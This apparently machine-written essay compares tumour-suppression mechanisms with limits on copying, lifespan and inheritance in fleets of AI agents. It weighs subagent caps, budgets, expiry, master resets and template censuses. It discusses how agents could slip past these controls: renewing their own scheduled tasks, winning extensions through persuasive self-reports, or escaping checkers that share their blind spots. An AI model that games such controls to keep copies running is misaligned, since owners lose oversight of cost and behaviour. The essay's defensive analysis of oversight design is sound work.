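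A change in the mix of agents isn't enough on its own to show runaway selection, because people often change the mix on purpose. When Anthropic updates its research system, it gradually moves traffic from the old version to the new one while both keep running. On a chart, the new version would look like a spreading clone. If the engineers prefer the new version because it works better, the change is selection in Lewontin's broad sense, but it serves the owner.

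The company would therefore also need to know why the eager template gained jobs. It might be the default in a menu, or the company might have started taking on larger jobs that suit it. Randomly assigning similar jobs to the two templates would remove differences in the kind of work each receives. Swapping their names and places in the menu would show whether the advantage comes from the instructions in the file or from how the file is listed, which matters because only an advantage that comes with the file can pass to its successors.

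Organisational growth needs a different test because, like a badly specified reward, it would appear as a change in behaviour. The company could give a random half of its jobs twice the usual allowance for subagents. If orchestrators use up the extra allowance without producing better work, Parkinson's and Niskanen's theories are the better guide. To test the reward, the company could retrain a copy of an orchestrator without the reward for starting subagents and compare it with the original on the same jobs.

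These tests don't always identify a single explanation. For example, a reward can make an orchestrator eager, a generous budget can let it act on that eagerness, and a scheduler that favors fast results can then choose its template more often. The table shows how much of the evidence needed to establish selection each main case provides.

| Case | Record of descent | Copying rates compared | Mix shifts while templates stay fixed |
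|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early research agents | None reported | No | None reported |
| Kimi K2.5's orchestrator | One orchestrator in training | No | No, training changed the orchestrator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Complete | Yes, under the researchers' rule | In an archive, not a working fleet |
| Shao and colleagues' AFlow test | A search among variants | No | No working fleet |
| Shao and colleagues' memory tests | No competing lineages | No | No, the memory changed |

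The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, but it keeps old agents in an archive permanently, and the researchers chose how often each agent reproduced. It shows that selection among agent templates can work, but not that a company's ordinary schedules and ratings produce the same process unnoticed.

Company logs could help answer that. Anthropic already monitors its research agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions, but it doesn't report in its post how many copies are made of each version of a prompt. To establish a convincing field case, researchers would have to follow a template whose share grows month after month while its behaviour stays the same, trace the growth to something its successors inherit, and find that the owner gets less for its money as a result. None of these experiments or company reports documents such a case.

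## Which limits on copying and lifespan carry over from bodies to AI agents?

Developers already limit how far their agents can multiply, mostly to control costs, so an owner can have some protection against runaway copying before anyone documents a case of it. Bodies have similar limits: most of their cells can divide only a certain number of times, need signals from other cells before dividing, and self-destruct when badly damaged. Biologists call these defences tumour suppression, a term for any way a body prevents, limits or removes harmful cell lineages.

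### Counting divisions

Telomeres are stretches of DNA that cap the ends of chromosomes, and in most body cells they get shorter with each division. When they become critically short, the cell either dies or becomes senescent, meaning it stays alive but no longer divides. In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead reported that human cells in a dish stop dividing after roughly 50 doublings, a cap biologists now call the Hayflick limit.

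A limit of fifty doublings looks far too high to stop a tumour. If no cells were lost, one cell would become 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, dozens of times as many as a human body contains.

But tumours lose many of their cells. Suppose 40% of the new cells die or stop dividing after each round. The clone then grows by a factor of 1.2 per round instead of 2, and 50 rounds produce only about 9,000 cells.

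Most cancers also need several mutations in a row, and each new clone starts from a single cell that has already used up some of its divisions. If a clone has to reach a million cells before one of them acquires the next mutation, it needs about 20 doublings, even if no cells die. With a limit of about 50 doublings, two such clones in a row would use up 40, so a third would stop at about 1,000 cells.

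About nine in ten human cancers produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. This suggests that the limit telomeres place on cell division is a real barrier, since a cell lineage usually has to get around it to become a cancer. *How Cancer Shapes Evolution and How Evolution Shapes Cancer* (Casás-Selves and DeGregori, 2011) adds that larger animals seem to rely on this limit more than smaller ones. Both findings are indirect evidence, because neither measures how many tumours short telomeres prevented.

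The AI counterpart is a cap on generations of subagents. If every agent starts five subagents and the cap allows three generations below the first agent, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. A fourth generation would raise the total to 781 and a fifth to 3,906.

Several agent products have such a cap, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code (*Create custom subagents*), OpenAI's coding agent Codex (*Subagents*), and the open-source agent program OpenClaw (*Nested sub-agents and authentication*). The table gives the default limits, which users can change.

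| Product | Generations of subagents | Running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 subagents |
| Codex | 1 | 6 agent threads |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 8 overall, 5 per parent agent |

The right depth limit isn't obvious. Anthropic first let Claude Code's subagents start their own subagents in June 2026, up to five levels deep. It switched this off by default in July, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), and the default is now three levels. OpenAI advises Codex users to stay at one level unless they specifically need more, because with more levels, broad instructions to delegate can cause "repeated fan-out".

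At the depth limit, Claude Code normally takes away the tool that starts subagents, so the agent has to do the remaining work itself. This is similar to senescence, since the agent can still work but can't multiply.

The comparison with telomeres fails in an important way. Cell division shortens the telomeres in both resulting cells, but when an agent starts a subagent, only the subagent is a generation further down, so the parent can immediately start another. The total of 156 is therefore correct only if every agent stops after starting five.

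None of the limits in the table enforces that. An orchestrator limited to five active children can start five subagents, wait for them to finish and start five more. Anthropic states that a Claude Code session has no limit on the total number of subagents.

A closer analogue of telomeres would give every agent a counter. Each time an agent started a subagent, its own counter would drop by one, and the subagent would begin with the same reduced number. An agent that began with a counter of *n* could have at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> agents in its tree, including itself, however long it ran. With *n* = 7, the maximum would be 128.

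A simpler solution is to count every agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts that Claude writes to coordinate many agents. Each run of a script can start at most 1,000 agents, which stops a runaway loop however wide or deep the tree is. But the count restarts with every run, and in one mode Claude can turn a single request into several runs, for example one to understand the code, one to change it and one to check the change.

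The main weakness of all these caps as a defence against selection is that they reset. Germline cells keep their telomeres long, so each new body begins with a fresh allowance of divisions. Likewise, each new job begins with a fresh agent at the top of a new tree. If the software company's scheduler picks one coding template 10% more often every day, that template can take over the company's work without any agent reaching the generation cap.

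### Waiting for permission

A healthy cell normally replicates only with "permission" from its neighbours, which trigger the release of growth signals, as Aktipis puts it in Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*. Healthy cells in a dish also usually stop dividing once they cover the surface and press against one another, which biologists call contact inhibition. Cancer cells often keep dividing and pile up.

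Dividing in the wrong place can also trigger a cell's own death. Casás-Selves and DeGregori give the example of a cell that divides outside a well-ordered duct.

Most of the evidence that these controls suppress tumours comes from how cancers escape them. The standard list of cancer's hallmarks includes needing no outside growth signals and ignoring signals to stop, and some cancer cells supply growth signals to one another. Better evidence comes from the liver cancer cells that behaved normally when researchers scattered them among healthy cells, because their behaviour changed with their surroundings.

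For AI agents, the counterpart of a growth signal is a budget that someone else grants. In July 2026 Anthropic extended a spending cap in Claude Code to cover subagents, so Claude can't start more subagents once spending reaches the cap. A hard budget would prevent the runaway spending that can happen when a fleet has no size limit.

A limit works only if the agents can't raise or ignore it. Some limits in Claude's workflows are only advice. By default, most users' workflows include a guideline to aim for fewer than ten agents, but a prompt that calls for more overrides it. A warning appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use over 1.5 million tokens, but Anthropic notes that the warning doesn't pause or limit the run.

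Claude Code's limit of 20 subagents at a time is closer to contact inhibition. Once 20 are running, an attempt to start another fails, and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry. However, resuming a finished subagent takes up a slot without any check on how many others are running, so the number running can exceed 20.

A limit on crowding, meaning how many subagents run at once, also does little to limit the total number. If each subagent takes ten minutes and a new one starts as soon as a slot opens, 20 slots allow 2,880 subagents a day.

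The more serious problem for the cancer comparison is that a budget limits how many copies run but not which templates they come from. In the earlier two-template example, the fleet never exceeded its 1,000 slots, yet copies of the wasteful template filled almost all of them. Similarly, in a healthy oesophagus, clones with NOTCH1 mutations can replace most of the lining while the tissue keeps roughly its normal thickness.

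Whether a lineage takes over a fixed space depends on its competitors. Casás-Selves and DeGregori propose that a young, healthy population of stem cells resists takeover because its cells already fit their surroundings so well that a mutation is unlikely to improve on them. They compare such a population to a healthy lawn that leaves little room for weeds. Ageing or a carcinogen can damage the healthy cells, and then a mutation that used to be useless may give a cell an advantage. On this view, smoking promotes lung cancer partly by weakening the normal cells that would have held the mutants back.

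This theory is their own proposal, but it suggests a useful check for an owner. Suppose a change to the software company's test system makes its best coding template fail half its jobs. The scheduler will then send more work to a worse template that avoids the fault, even though neither that template nor the budget has changed. Repairing the good template may do more than tightening the budget.

The company could also give each template its own budget. If the old and new coders each get half the money, neither can crowd out the other, however often other agents request it. But a better coder then can't expand beyond its half until somebody moves money to it. A person again has to decide which template should get more copies, and still needs a good measure of value to do so.

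### Dying by default

The checkpoint protein p53 plays a central part in apoptosis, the controlled death of a cell. It receives signals about mutations and abnormal proteins from elsewhere in the cell. It can start DNA repair first, so that the cell dies only if the repair isn't enough.

There is strong evidence that p53 suppresses tumours in people. Those with Li-Fraumeni syndrome inherit only one working copy of TP53, the gene for p53, instead of two, and are extremely susceptible to cancer. Scientific American also describes test-tube experiments in which researchers added the elephant version of the gene to bone-cancer cells from humans and dogs. This restored damaged p53 functions and strengthened the cells' apoptosis response.

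Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey applied the idea of programmed cell death, or apoptosis, to software agents in a series of papers that began in the mid-2000s with *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*. They proposed that the agents should be able to destroy themselves. In the version they called death by default, an agent shuts down unless it keeps receiving a signal to stay alive. Some of this work concerned agents for space missions, where operators may be unable to reach a faulty one.

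An agent that shuts down by default is more like a cell that depends on survival signals than like p53. A p53-style check has to detect that something is wrong, whereas the agent shuts down whenever its signal is absent. This helps if the problem is the number of copies, because each copy might pass any check of its own behaviour.

Claude Code already puts a similar limit on recurring tasks. Seven days after it is created, a task runs one last time and then deletes itself. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* says this rule "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Codex limits each subagent in certain batch jobs to 1,800 seconds by default. OpenClaw lets users set a time limit for subagents or remove it by setting it to zero.

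Expiry works best against templates that gain copies by running longer. In the earlier example, one template had a three-to-one lead because its copies ran for three days. It would lose that lead if every copy expired after a day.

The result is less clear once copies can win extensions. Suppose the company ends each copy after a day unless a reviewer renews it. Copies that win renewal 80% of the time last five days on average, and those that win it 90% of the time last ten. A slightly better renewal rate therefore doubles the number of copies running. The rule favours copies that write persuasive reports if the reviewer relies on what they say about themselves, but it favours useful copies if the reviewer checks whether anyone used their work last week.

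A renewal rule should therefore require a reason from outside the agent. The seven-day rule in Claude Code doesn't require one. A user can extend a task by cancelling and recreating it, and Claude has the tools to do both, so an agent told to keep a check running could probably renew it every week without anybody asking whether the check was still useful. Anthropic directs users to other kinds of scheduled task for longer-lasting work.

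Stopping a parent doesn't necessarily stop its children. When a cell dies by apoptosis, any daughter cells it has already produced live on. OpenClaw has a stronger limit than the body, because cancelling an orchestrator also cancels its descendants. Turning off workflows in Claude Code prevents new ones from starting but doesn't stop a run already in progress.

Even if every copy expires on time, the template stays on file, and the scheduler can start a thousand new copies the next morning. To limit the lineage, the company would have to let templates expire too. For instance, the scheduler could drop each template after three months unless someone outside the team that built it shows that it is still worth its cost.

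### Do larger fleets need stronger defences?

Cancer risk doesn't rise in proportion to body size. If every cell had the same chance of starting a cancer, an animal with a thousand times as many cells would have about a thousand times the risk, as long as the risk stayed small. The Oxford epidemiologist Richard Peto and his colleagues pointed out this discrepancy in 1977, and biologists call it Peto's paradox.

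In 2021, Aktipis treated Peto's paradox as well established. Her group had found that large, long-lived species get cancer at essentially the same rates as small, short-lived ones, which suggested that large animals have better defences against it. Elephants have 40 copies of their version of TP53, and their ancestors gained more copies as they grew larger. Humpback whales have extra copies of genes involved in apoptosis, while smaller whales and dolphins have fewer.

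In 2025, two comparisons across species challenged Peto's paradox. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, by Compton, Aktipis and colleagues, examined 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species and found that tumours were more common in heavier species. For malignant tumours, the link appeared only after adjusting for length of pregnancy. *No Evidence for Peto's Paradox in Terrestrial Vertebrates*, by Butler and colleagues, also found more cancer in larger species of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles.

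The 2025 results count heavily against the paradox if it claims that cancer has no connection with size, but the weaker claim that cancer rises much less than the number of cells still holds. Suppose a three-kilogram animal has a 5% lifetime risk of cancer. A 3,000-kilogram elephant with the same risk per cell would be almost certain to get cancer, but far fewer elephants get it.

Butler and colleagues also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors had grown large quickly had less cancer than their size would suggest, which is a sign of better defences. Large bodies therefore still seem likely to have needed stronger tumour suppression. Elephants' extra TP53 copies plausibly provide some of that protection, but comparing species can't show how much.

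The same reasoning applies to AI agents only if more copies mean more chances for a harmful heritable change. If all of a company's copies start from one checked file and save nothing, running 100,000 instead of 1,000 creates no new variants. A larger fleet would waste more money if the file were bad, but it wouldn't make a bad file more likely.

Size matters much more if every copy can save something that later copies inherit. Suppose one job in a million leaves behind a note that makes future agents wasteful. The company should expect such a note about once every three years at 1,000 jobs a day, and about once every ten days at 100,000 jobs a day. One extra independent control that fails one time in a thousand would offset a thousandfold increase in size, according to the multi-gate formula for cancer.

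Elephants' 40 gene copies may be a poor guide to adding that control. Extra copies of a gene are useful partly because a mutation in one leaves the others working, but forty identical monitors would all miss the same wasteful templates. If one monitor misses 10% of bad templates, a second with the same miss rate would cut this to 1% only if its mistakes were independent of the first's.

One setting can also switch off several controls together, which a mutation in a single gene copy can't do. Claude Code has an optional mode called ultracode, in which Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task. Anthropic says ultracode removes the large-workflow warning and the limit on how many subagents Claude can run at once. In the mode where Claude Code approves most actions automatically, ultracode also removes the request for approval before the first workflow. Users turn ultracode on deliberately,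 and it doesn't remove the cap of 1,000 agents per run. But an owner who treated the checks it does remove as independent would overestimate the protection they provide.

### The price of suppression

Tissues need new cells to replace old ones and heal wounds, so a defence against cancer that stops cells from dividing can also stop repairs. Casás-Selves and DeGregori note that cell death and senescence caused by short telomeres may contribute to the decline of tissues with age. Evolution can still favour such a defence if it protects animals young enough to reproduce and does its damage later in life.

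The longer an animal is likely to live, the more it benefits from protection against cancer. Laboratory mice tend to develop cancer in their second and third years, but wild mice rarely live longer than one year, because cold, hunger, disease or predators kill them first. A wild mouse therefore usually does better to use its energy for surviving and breeding early than for preventing cancer at age two.

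Two mouse experiments from 2002 show that the side effects of a defence also depend on how it works. Tyner and colleagues found that mice with a mutation that made p53 overactive had fewer tumours than normal but aged early and died younger. García-Cao and colleagues instead gave mice extra copies of the normal p53 gene, along with the DNA that controls when it is active. These mice also resisted tumours but aged normally. A defence that responds more strongly to damage may therefore do much less harm than one that is always partly switched on.

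For an owner of AI agents, the equivalent of lost repair is useful work that stops too early. Suppose the software company runs 1,000 subagents with a limit of 30 minutes each, and 50 of them have jobs that need 40 minutes. The limit wastes 25 hours of agent time and leaves 50 jobs unfinished. But if a stuck agent would otherwise run for a week before anyone noticed, the limit saves almost 168 hours each time it stops one. Leaving aside the value of the unfinished jobs, the limit saves more agent time than it wastes if more than about one agent in 6,700 gets stuck.

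How much work must be repeated also depends on how the system stops an agent. If a user stops a single agent in the middle of one of Claude's workflows and later relaunches the run, that agent starts over, and so does every agent that started after it, including those that had finished. If the second of 100 agents is stopped, 99 run again. Stopping the whole run means repeating less work, because the finished agents normally keep their results. A limit on a subagent's number of steps, which users can set, means repeating even less, because Claude Code returns the partial work and Claude can resume the subagent where it left off.

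A limit can also change which templates spread. If a coding template gives its subagents 40-minute jobs, the 30-minute limit will stop all of them, while a template that splits the same jobs in half will finish every piece. A scheduler that favours completed work will then start the second template more often. The limit would protect the company against stuck agents, but it would also favour templates that split jobs finely, which is what made the wasteful template expensive.

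## Which limits on inheritance, and which forms of detection, carry over?

Caps, budgets and expiry dates limit how many copies of an agent run and for how long, but the next morning's copies still inherit the same file. Bodies also have some defences that act on what cells inherit and others that find harmful cells after they appear.

### Keeping most divisions off the main line

Every day a person loses about 100 billion blood cells and 10 billion cells from the small intestine. Stem cells divide to replace them, and each division can introduce a new mutation.

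Suppose one stem cell must supply a million cells. If it makes them one at a time, it divides a million times, and the last cell descends from a line of a million divisions. If every new cell also divides at each step, 20 steps produce a million cells, and no cell has more than 20 divisions in its line. The total is about a million divisions either way, but branching spreads them over many short lines.

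Suppose a gene has a one-in-a-million chance of mutating at each division. If one cell produces a million others one at a time, the last is a million divisions from the start and has about a 63% chance of carrying a mutation in that gene. If the cells are produced by repeated doubling instead, each cell at the tip of the tree is only about 20 divisions from the start, and its chance is about 0.002%.

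Derényi and Szöllősi (2017) explain in *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism* that a perfect tree of cell divisions can't maintain a tissue for life, because every division would have to be timed exactly and losing one early cell would remove a whole branch. Real tissues instead use a hierarchy in which a few slowly dividing stem cells supply faster-dividing cells, which supply still faster ones, ending in mature cells that can't divide. With enough levels, no lineage needs more than log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) + 2 divisions to produce *N* mature cells from one stem cell, or about 22 for a million. In this ideal arrangement, each stem cell divides only about 1.4 times after the tissue has developed.

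Their calculation leaves out selection. Pepper, Sprouffske and Maley (2007) included it in a computer simulation in *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*. They gave one cell a mutation that made it divide faster or die less often, then checked whether its descendants came to fill more than 90% of the tissue. The descendants of a mutant stem cell sometimes did, but those of a mutant intermediate cell never did, however large its advantage, because they kept maturing and leaving the tissue. Cairns had this kind of protection in mind in 1975.

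The protection fails if a mutation stops a cell from maturing. That cell, which should have been temporary, then becomes a permanent source of new cells, and selection can act on its descendants.

Having too few levels also weakens the defence, as Demeter, Derényi and Szöllősi (2022), in *Trade-off between reducing mutational accumulation and increasing commitment to differentiation*, show. Let γ be the factor by which each level produces cells faster than the level before it, and let *s* be the strength of a driver mutation that helps a cell renew itself instead of maturing. The number of such mutations an intermediate cell needs before its lineage can grow without limit is

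$$d = \left\lceil \frac{1}{s(\gamma - 1)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A low γ therefore makes intermediate cells harder to turn into a cancer. But a tissue with few levels needs a high γ to keep its stem cells from dividing too often. The table applies the formula to a stem cell that supplies a million mature cells, with *s* = 0.1.

| Levels of dividing cells | γ that keeps lines shortest | Driver mutations needed |
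|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 16 | 1 |
| 10 | about 4 | 4 |
| 20 | about 2 | 10 |

A five-level tissue could also have a γ of 2, but each stem cell would then have to divide about 62,500 times instead of 16.

Not all real tissues reach the ideal. Across 31 tissues, a hundredfold increase in stem cell divisions goes with only a tenfold increase in cancer, so the tissues whose stem cells divide most seem to be the best protected per division. Demeter and colleagues suggest that evolution stops improving a tissue's protection once its cancers are so rare that more protection would hardly affect survival.

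The counterpart for AI agents is to start every copy from a master template, never from the latest copy. If the software company does this every morning, no coder carries more than one day's changes, so changes can't build up as they do when each job starts from the last saved version. The company also has an advantage over the body, because a stem cell risks a mutation whenever it divides, while reading a file a million times doesn't alter it.

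This defence has the same weak point as the tissue hierarchy. Someone may like how yesterday's coding agent worked and save it under a new name, which turns a temporary copy into a lasting source. Changes can then build up in the new line even though the master is intact.

### Small groups

The stem cells of the colon are divided among millions of separate crypts, so they don't all compete with one another. The Moran process, a standard model of competition between cells, keeps the number of cells fixed at *N*. At each step one cell divides, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its daughter replaces a randomly chosen cell. In *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?*, Hindersin, Werner and colleagues (2016) use this model to ask how a tissue should arrange its stem cells.

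Suppose one mutant has fitness *r* and every other cell has fitness 1. Whenever the number of mutants changes, it is *r* times as likely to go up by one as to go down by one. The mutant lineage is therefore like a gambler who starts with one coin, has slightly favourable odds on every bet, and plays until he has either *N* coins or none. The chance that the mutants take over the whole group is

$$\phi = \frac{1 - 1/r}{1 - 1/r^N}$$

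For a neutral mutant, with *r* = 1, the chance is simply 1/*N*.

| Group size | Mutant with fitness 1.1 | Neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cells | 0.148 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 cells | 0.091 | 0.001 |

A 10% advantage raises a mutant's chances of taking over about 1.5-fold in a group of ten cells and 91-fold in a group of a thousand. The advantage adds little in the small group because luck alone can easily carry a lineage from one cell to ten. Luck almost never carries a lineage from one cell to a thousand, so nearly all the lineages that get that far have an advantage.

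The mutant is more likely to take over the small group than the large one, but the small group has only ten cells. If 1,000 cells live in 100 separate groups, a new mutant's expected gain is 0.148 × 10, or about 1.5 cells. If they form one large group, the expected gain is about 91 cells.

Keeping groups small doesn't stop a mutation with a large advantage from taking over the group where it arises. *Stem cells in homeostasis and cancer of the gut* reports that each crypt has five to seven working stem cells. A normal one has a 12.5% to 20% chance of eventually replacing the others, while one with a certain mutation in the cancer gene *Kras* has a 60% to 70% chance. In the mouse experiments of *Biased competition between Lgr5 intestinal stem cells driven by oncogenic mutation*, *Kras* mutants filled some crypts within one or two weeks, and no normal lineage did so in that time. The mutants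 still fill only one crypt out of millions, because its walls confine them, but they spread further if the crypt itself divides.

Hindersin and colleagues also point out that weak selection lets harmful mutations spread. According to estimates in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in modeling cancer evolution*, one p53 mutation gives a mouse's gut stem cell a fitness of 0.96, slightly below normal. The Moran formula gives such a mutant practically no chance of taking over a group of 1,000 cells, but about an 8% chance in a group of ten. If the gut then becomes inflamed, the mutant's fitness rises to about 1.16. Small groups can therefore preserve a mutation that selection would have removed from a larger one, and it may become dangerous later.

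Whether small groups help overall depends on which mutations are common. Hindersin and colleagues compare a large, well-mixed population with one whose structure removes selection completely. The structure slows the build-up of mutations only if more than about one mutation in *N* is advantageous, where *N* is the number of cells.

For the software company, the counterpart would be separate teams that each keep their own templates and choose only among those. A wasteful template that wins in one team then can't spread to the others. This confinement carries over well, but the role of luck may not. If a scheduler gives a template exactly 10% more slots each day, chance plays no part and the template will take over a small team as surely as a large one. But a worse template can win by luck if, for instance, a team judges each template on only a few jobs.

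The teams also stay separate only while they share nothing that affects copying. A shared skill library can quickly spread a habit to all of them. A manager who copies the busiest team's templates to the others has the same effect as a crypt that divides.

### One starting cell and a reserved germline

An animal that begins as a single fertilised egg starts with almost no differences among its cells. If its offspring instead grew from random clumps of 1,000 of its cells, and a tenth of its cells carried a mutation that made them multiply too fast, almost every clump would contain about 100 mutants. The competition among cells would then continue in the next generation where it left off.

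If each offspring grows from one cell, nine in ten have no mutant cells and one in ten has only mutant cells. Selection can't favor mutants within an offspring because its cells are all the same type. The all-mutant animals also suffer the full harm of the mutation, so selection among animals can remove it.

Most animals go further by setting aside a germline early in life. A mutant lineage in the skin or colon then can't reach the offspring, however large it grows. According to Cadotte, Leo Buss counted this separation among the ways animals restrict competing cell lineages. Michod (2022) describes a reserved germline and the policing of cells as among the first functions that belonged to the group of cells as a whole. *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001) argues that a group of cells can't become an individual until it has evolved ways to reduce conflict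 among them.

Philosophers of biology call this suppression of evolution within the body "de-Darwinization". It is never complete. Godfrey-Smith (2009) notes in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that cell lineages inevitably diverge in a large, long-lived organism, and that in animals like us most copying errors must occur outside the germline because most cells are there.

His example of an old oak shows what happens without a reserved germline. Each branch grows from its own tip and makes its own pollen and seeds. Two branches may have separated hundreds of years ago, so a mutation that arose in one can pass to the tree's offspring without appearing in the other.

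DNA repair slows the divergence. The enzymes that copy DNA also proofread it, and other enzymes fix damage later. People who inherit a defect in DNA repair have a higher risk of cancer, which is the best evidence that repair protects against it. The multi-gate formula suggests why the effect can be large. Suppose repair normally catches 99 of every 100 errors. A lineage that loses it mutates 100 times as fast, and if a cancer needs three independent mutations, the risk of that cancer rises by a factor of up to 100<sup>3</sup>, or a million.

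An owner can copy this defence by regularly restoring all templates from a verified master, a saved set that people have tested and can check for changes. File checks already catch nearly all accidental errors, so the reset is mainly useful for removing changes that people or agents have saved.

A reset can also restore the mix of templates. In the example of templates A and B, if the company restores the original mix every ten cycles, B never exceeds 2.6% of the slots and output stays above 9,940 units. If the company waited 25 cycles, B would reach about 10%.

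The benefit disappears if the company updates the master to match usage. Suppose that at every reset it saves the current mix as the new master because that mix reflects what people run. B begins the second period with 2.6% of the slots and the third with 6.4%, and by the end of the fifth it has 54%. The germline has the same weakness in the testis, where selection among sperm-producing stem cells affects what children inherit.

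Anything harmful in the master also reaches every copy, much as a person who inherits a faulty APC gene has the fault in every cell.

Resets erase useful lessons along with harmful ones. The body loses useful changes this way too. Godfrey-Smith mentions the immune system as a case where genetic change among body cells is markedly useful, but children don't inherit the immune cells that their parents' bodies have improved. Unlike the body, a company can keep a useful lesson by testing it and then adding it to the master. For template B, the test would have to include the testing department's costs, or fine splitting would pass as an improvement.

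Müller and his co-authors want much stricter control. Their main recommendation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that humans must keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. They mean that standard for systems that might evolve on their own. For a fleet of obedient agents, controlling what enters the master would deal with most of the inherited change without people having to approve every new copy.

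### Finding what is spreading

The vertebrate immune system also detects dangerous cells directly. Lymphocytes, white blood cells that each recognise particular foreign or abnormal proteins, can destroy cancerous and precancerous cells. Patients with defective cellular immunity have a higher risk of cancer, which Casás-Selves and DeGregori cite as evidence that lymphocytes help protect people from it.

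The immune system can attack only what it can recognise, so it may miss a clone that looks normal. Researchers found the NOTCH1 clones in the oesophagus by sequencing the tissue and measuring how much of it each clone covered. Inspecting a single cell could not have revealed this.

Owners of AI agents mostly have monitors that check single agents or single actions, which are the counterpart of the lymphocytes. The counterpart of the sequencing would be a regular count of how many copies come from each template. In the two-template example, B grows from 10 slots to about 26 by cycle 10, while output drops by only 0.3%. That drop could easily be noise, and even if it weren't, it wouldn't show which template was responsible.

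A census would help even more with a series of quarterly losses each too small to set off an alarm, because a count of templates would make every takeover obvious.

Staff need to count agents by descent as well as by name. If they save 20 slightly different versions of B and each has 1% of the slots, no single version looks important, but together they make up a fifth of the fleet. Biologists avoid this mistake by grouping cells by the mutations they share.

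The owner can use a census to choose which templates to investigate, but not to judge whether their growth is bad, because a much better coding agent and a wasteful one can produce the same growth curve.

Large companies will probably use AI to do much of this checking. Checkers built from the same model share weights and training data, so if one misjudges a case, the others are likely to misjudge it too. If they also share a base model with the agents they check, they may have the same tendencies as those agents and fail to flag them as unusual.

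Suppose each checker misses 10% of wasteful templates. If five checkers erred independently, all five would miss the same template only once in 100,000 cases. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 5% of wasteful templates get past all of them, and adding another 50 checkers of the same kind wouldn't change that. These rates are invented. An owner would have to measure how much real checkers' misses overlap by giving them templates with known faults and counting how often they miss the same ones.

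Lymphocytes avoid much of this problem even though they all descend from the same fertilised egg. As they develop, they rearrange some of their genes at random, so they recognise different proteins and one may detect a protein that another misses. An owner can get some of the same variety by using checkers from different developers, adding simple programs that count copies and costs without a language model, and having people inspect a random sample.

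Removal also has to keep up with the supply of new cases. Suppose the fleet produces ten new wasteful templates a month and each monthly audit removes half of the existing ones. The number settles at about 20. If the fleet grows and produces more each month, the number keeps rising. Cadotte proves a general version of this result, in which the number of unauthorised copies grows without limit even though each one leaves fewer than one successor on average. Reducing how many bad copies appear requires control over their source, because better detection only removes them sooner.

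### What treatment leaves behind

Cancer treatment shows that removing cells can change the makeup of a population as well as shrink it. In *The clonal evolution of tumor cell populations* (1976), Nowell warned that a treatment designed for one patient's tumour might fail because a resistant line of cells emerged.

Suppose a tumour has a billion cells that a drug can kill and 1,000 that it can't. Treatment that kills every sensitive cell makes the tumour a million times smaller. But if the 1,000 survivors double once a month, the tumour is back to its old size in about 20 months, and now the drug doesn't work on any of it. This can happen even if the drug causes no resistance, because killing the sensitive cells removes the competitors of cells that were already resistant.

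Adaptive therapy, which the American cancer researcher Robert Gatenby and his colleagues proposed, tries to use the competition between drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells. Doctors give enough of the drug to shrink the tumour, then pause while many sensitive cells are still alive. These cells grow back and compete with the resistant ones for space and nutrients. If the tumour becomes too large, doctors restart treatment, and the drug still works on most of the cells.

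The strategy gives up on killing the whole tumour in the hope of controlling it for longer. It makes most sense when resistant cells are already present, since a drug that could kill every cell should be used to do so. It also depends on competition between resistant and sensitive cells. It works best if resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones when the drug is absent, for example because they use energy to pump the drug out. If they grow just as fast and the tumour has plenty of room, they will keep growing during the pauses.

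Removing some AI agent templates changes which lineages make up the rest, so an owner should take a new census after every removal.

### Ranking the defences

Selection needs variation, unequal copying and inheritance, so a defence that completely removes any one of them stops it. The table ranks the defences for an owner of AI agents by how fully they remove one of the three, strongest first. It includes the limits on copying and lifespan.

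| Defence | Condition it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a verified master, with regular resets | Inheritance of changes made during work | The master is bad, or usage decides what goes into it |
| A fixed budget for each template | Unequal copying between templates | Better templates can't expand either |
| File checks, the counterpart of DNA repair | Accidental variation | People and agents save harmful changes on purpose |
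| Small, separate groups | None fully, but they confine a template that spreads | Groups share a library or copy one another |
| Expiry of running copies | One cause of unequal copying, longer life | Templates gain copies in other ways |
| A census, followed by removal | None, but it can reverse a shift | The owner misjudges which growth is harmful |
| Generation caps and a total budget | None, but they limit the size of the fleet | One template fills the whole allowance |

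Resets rank first because they work without anyone knowing which template is harmful. Fixed budgets have the same advantage, but they also hold back useful templates. File checks rank lower than they would for a body, because copying errors supply much of the variation in a body but are rare in software.

A defence that ranks low can still be important. A hard spending limit removes none of the conditions for selection, but it may be all that keeps a fault from bankrupting the company overnight. The census is also more useful than its rank suggests. An owner who wants agents to keep learning from one another has to let some changes pass from copy to copy between resets, and a census can show which of those changes are spreading in time to leave them out of the next master.
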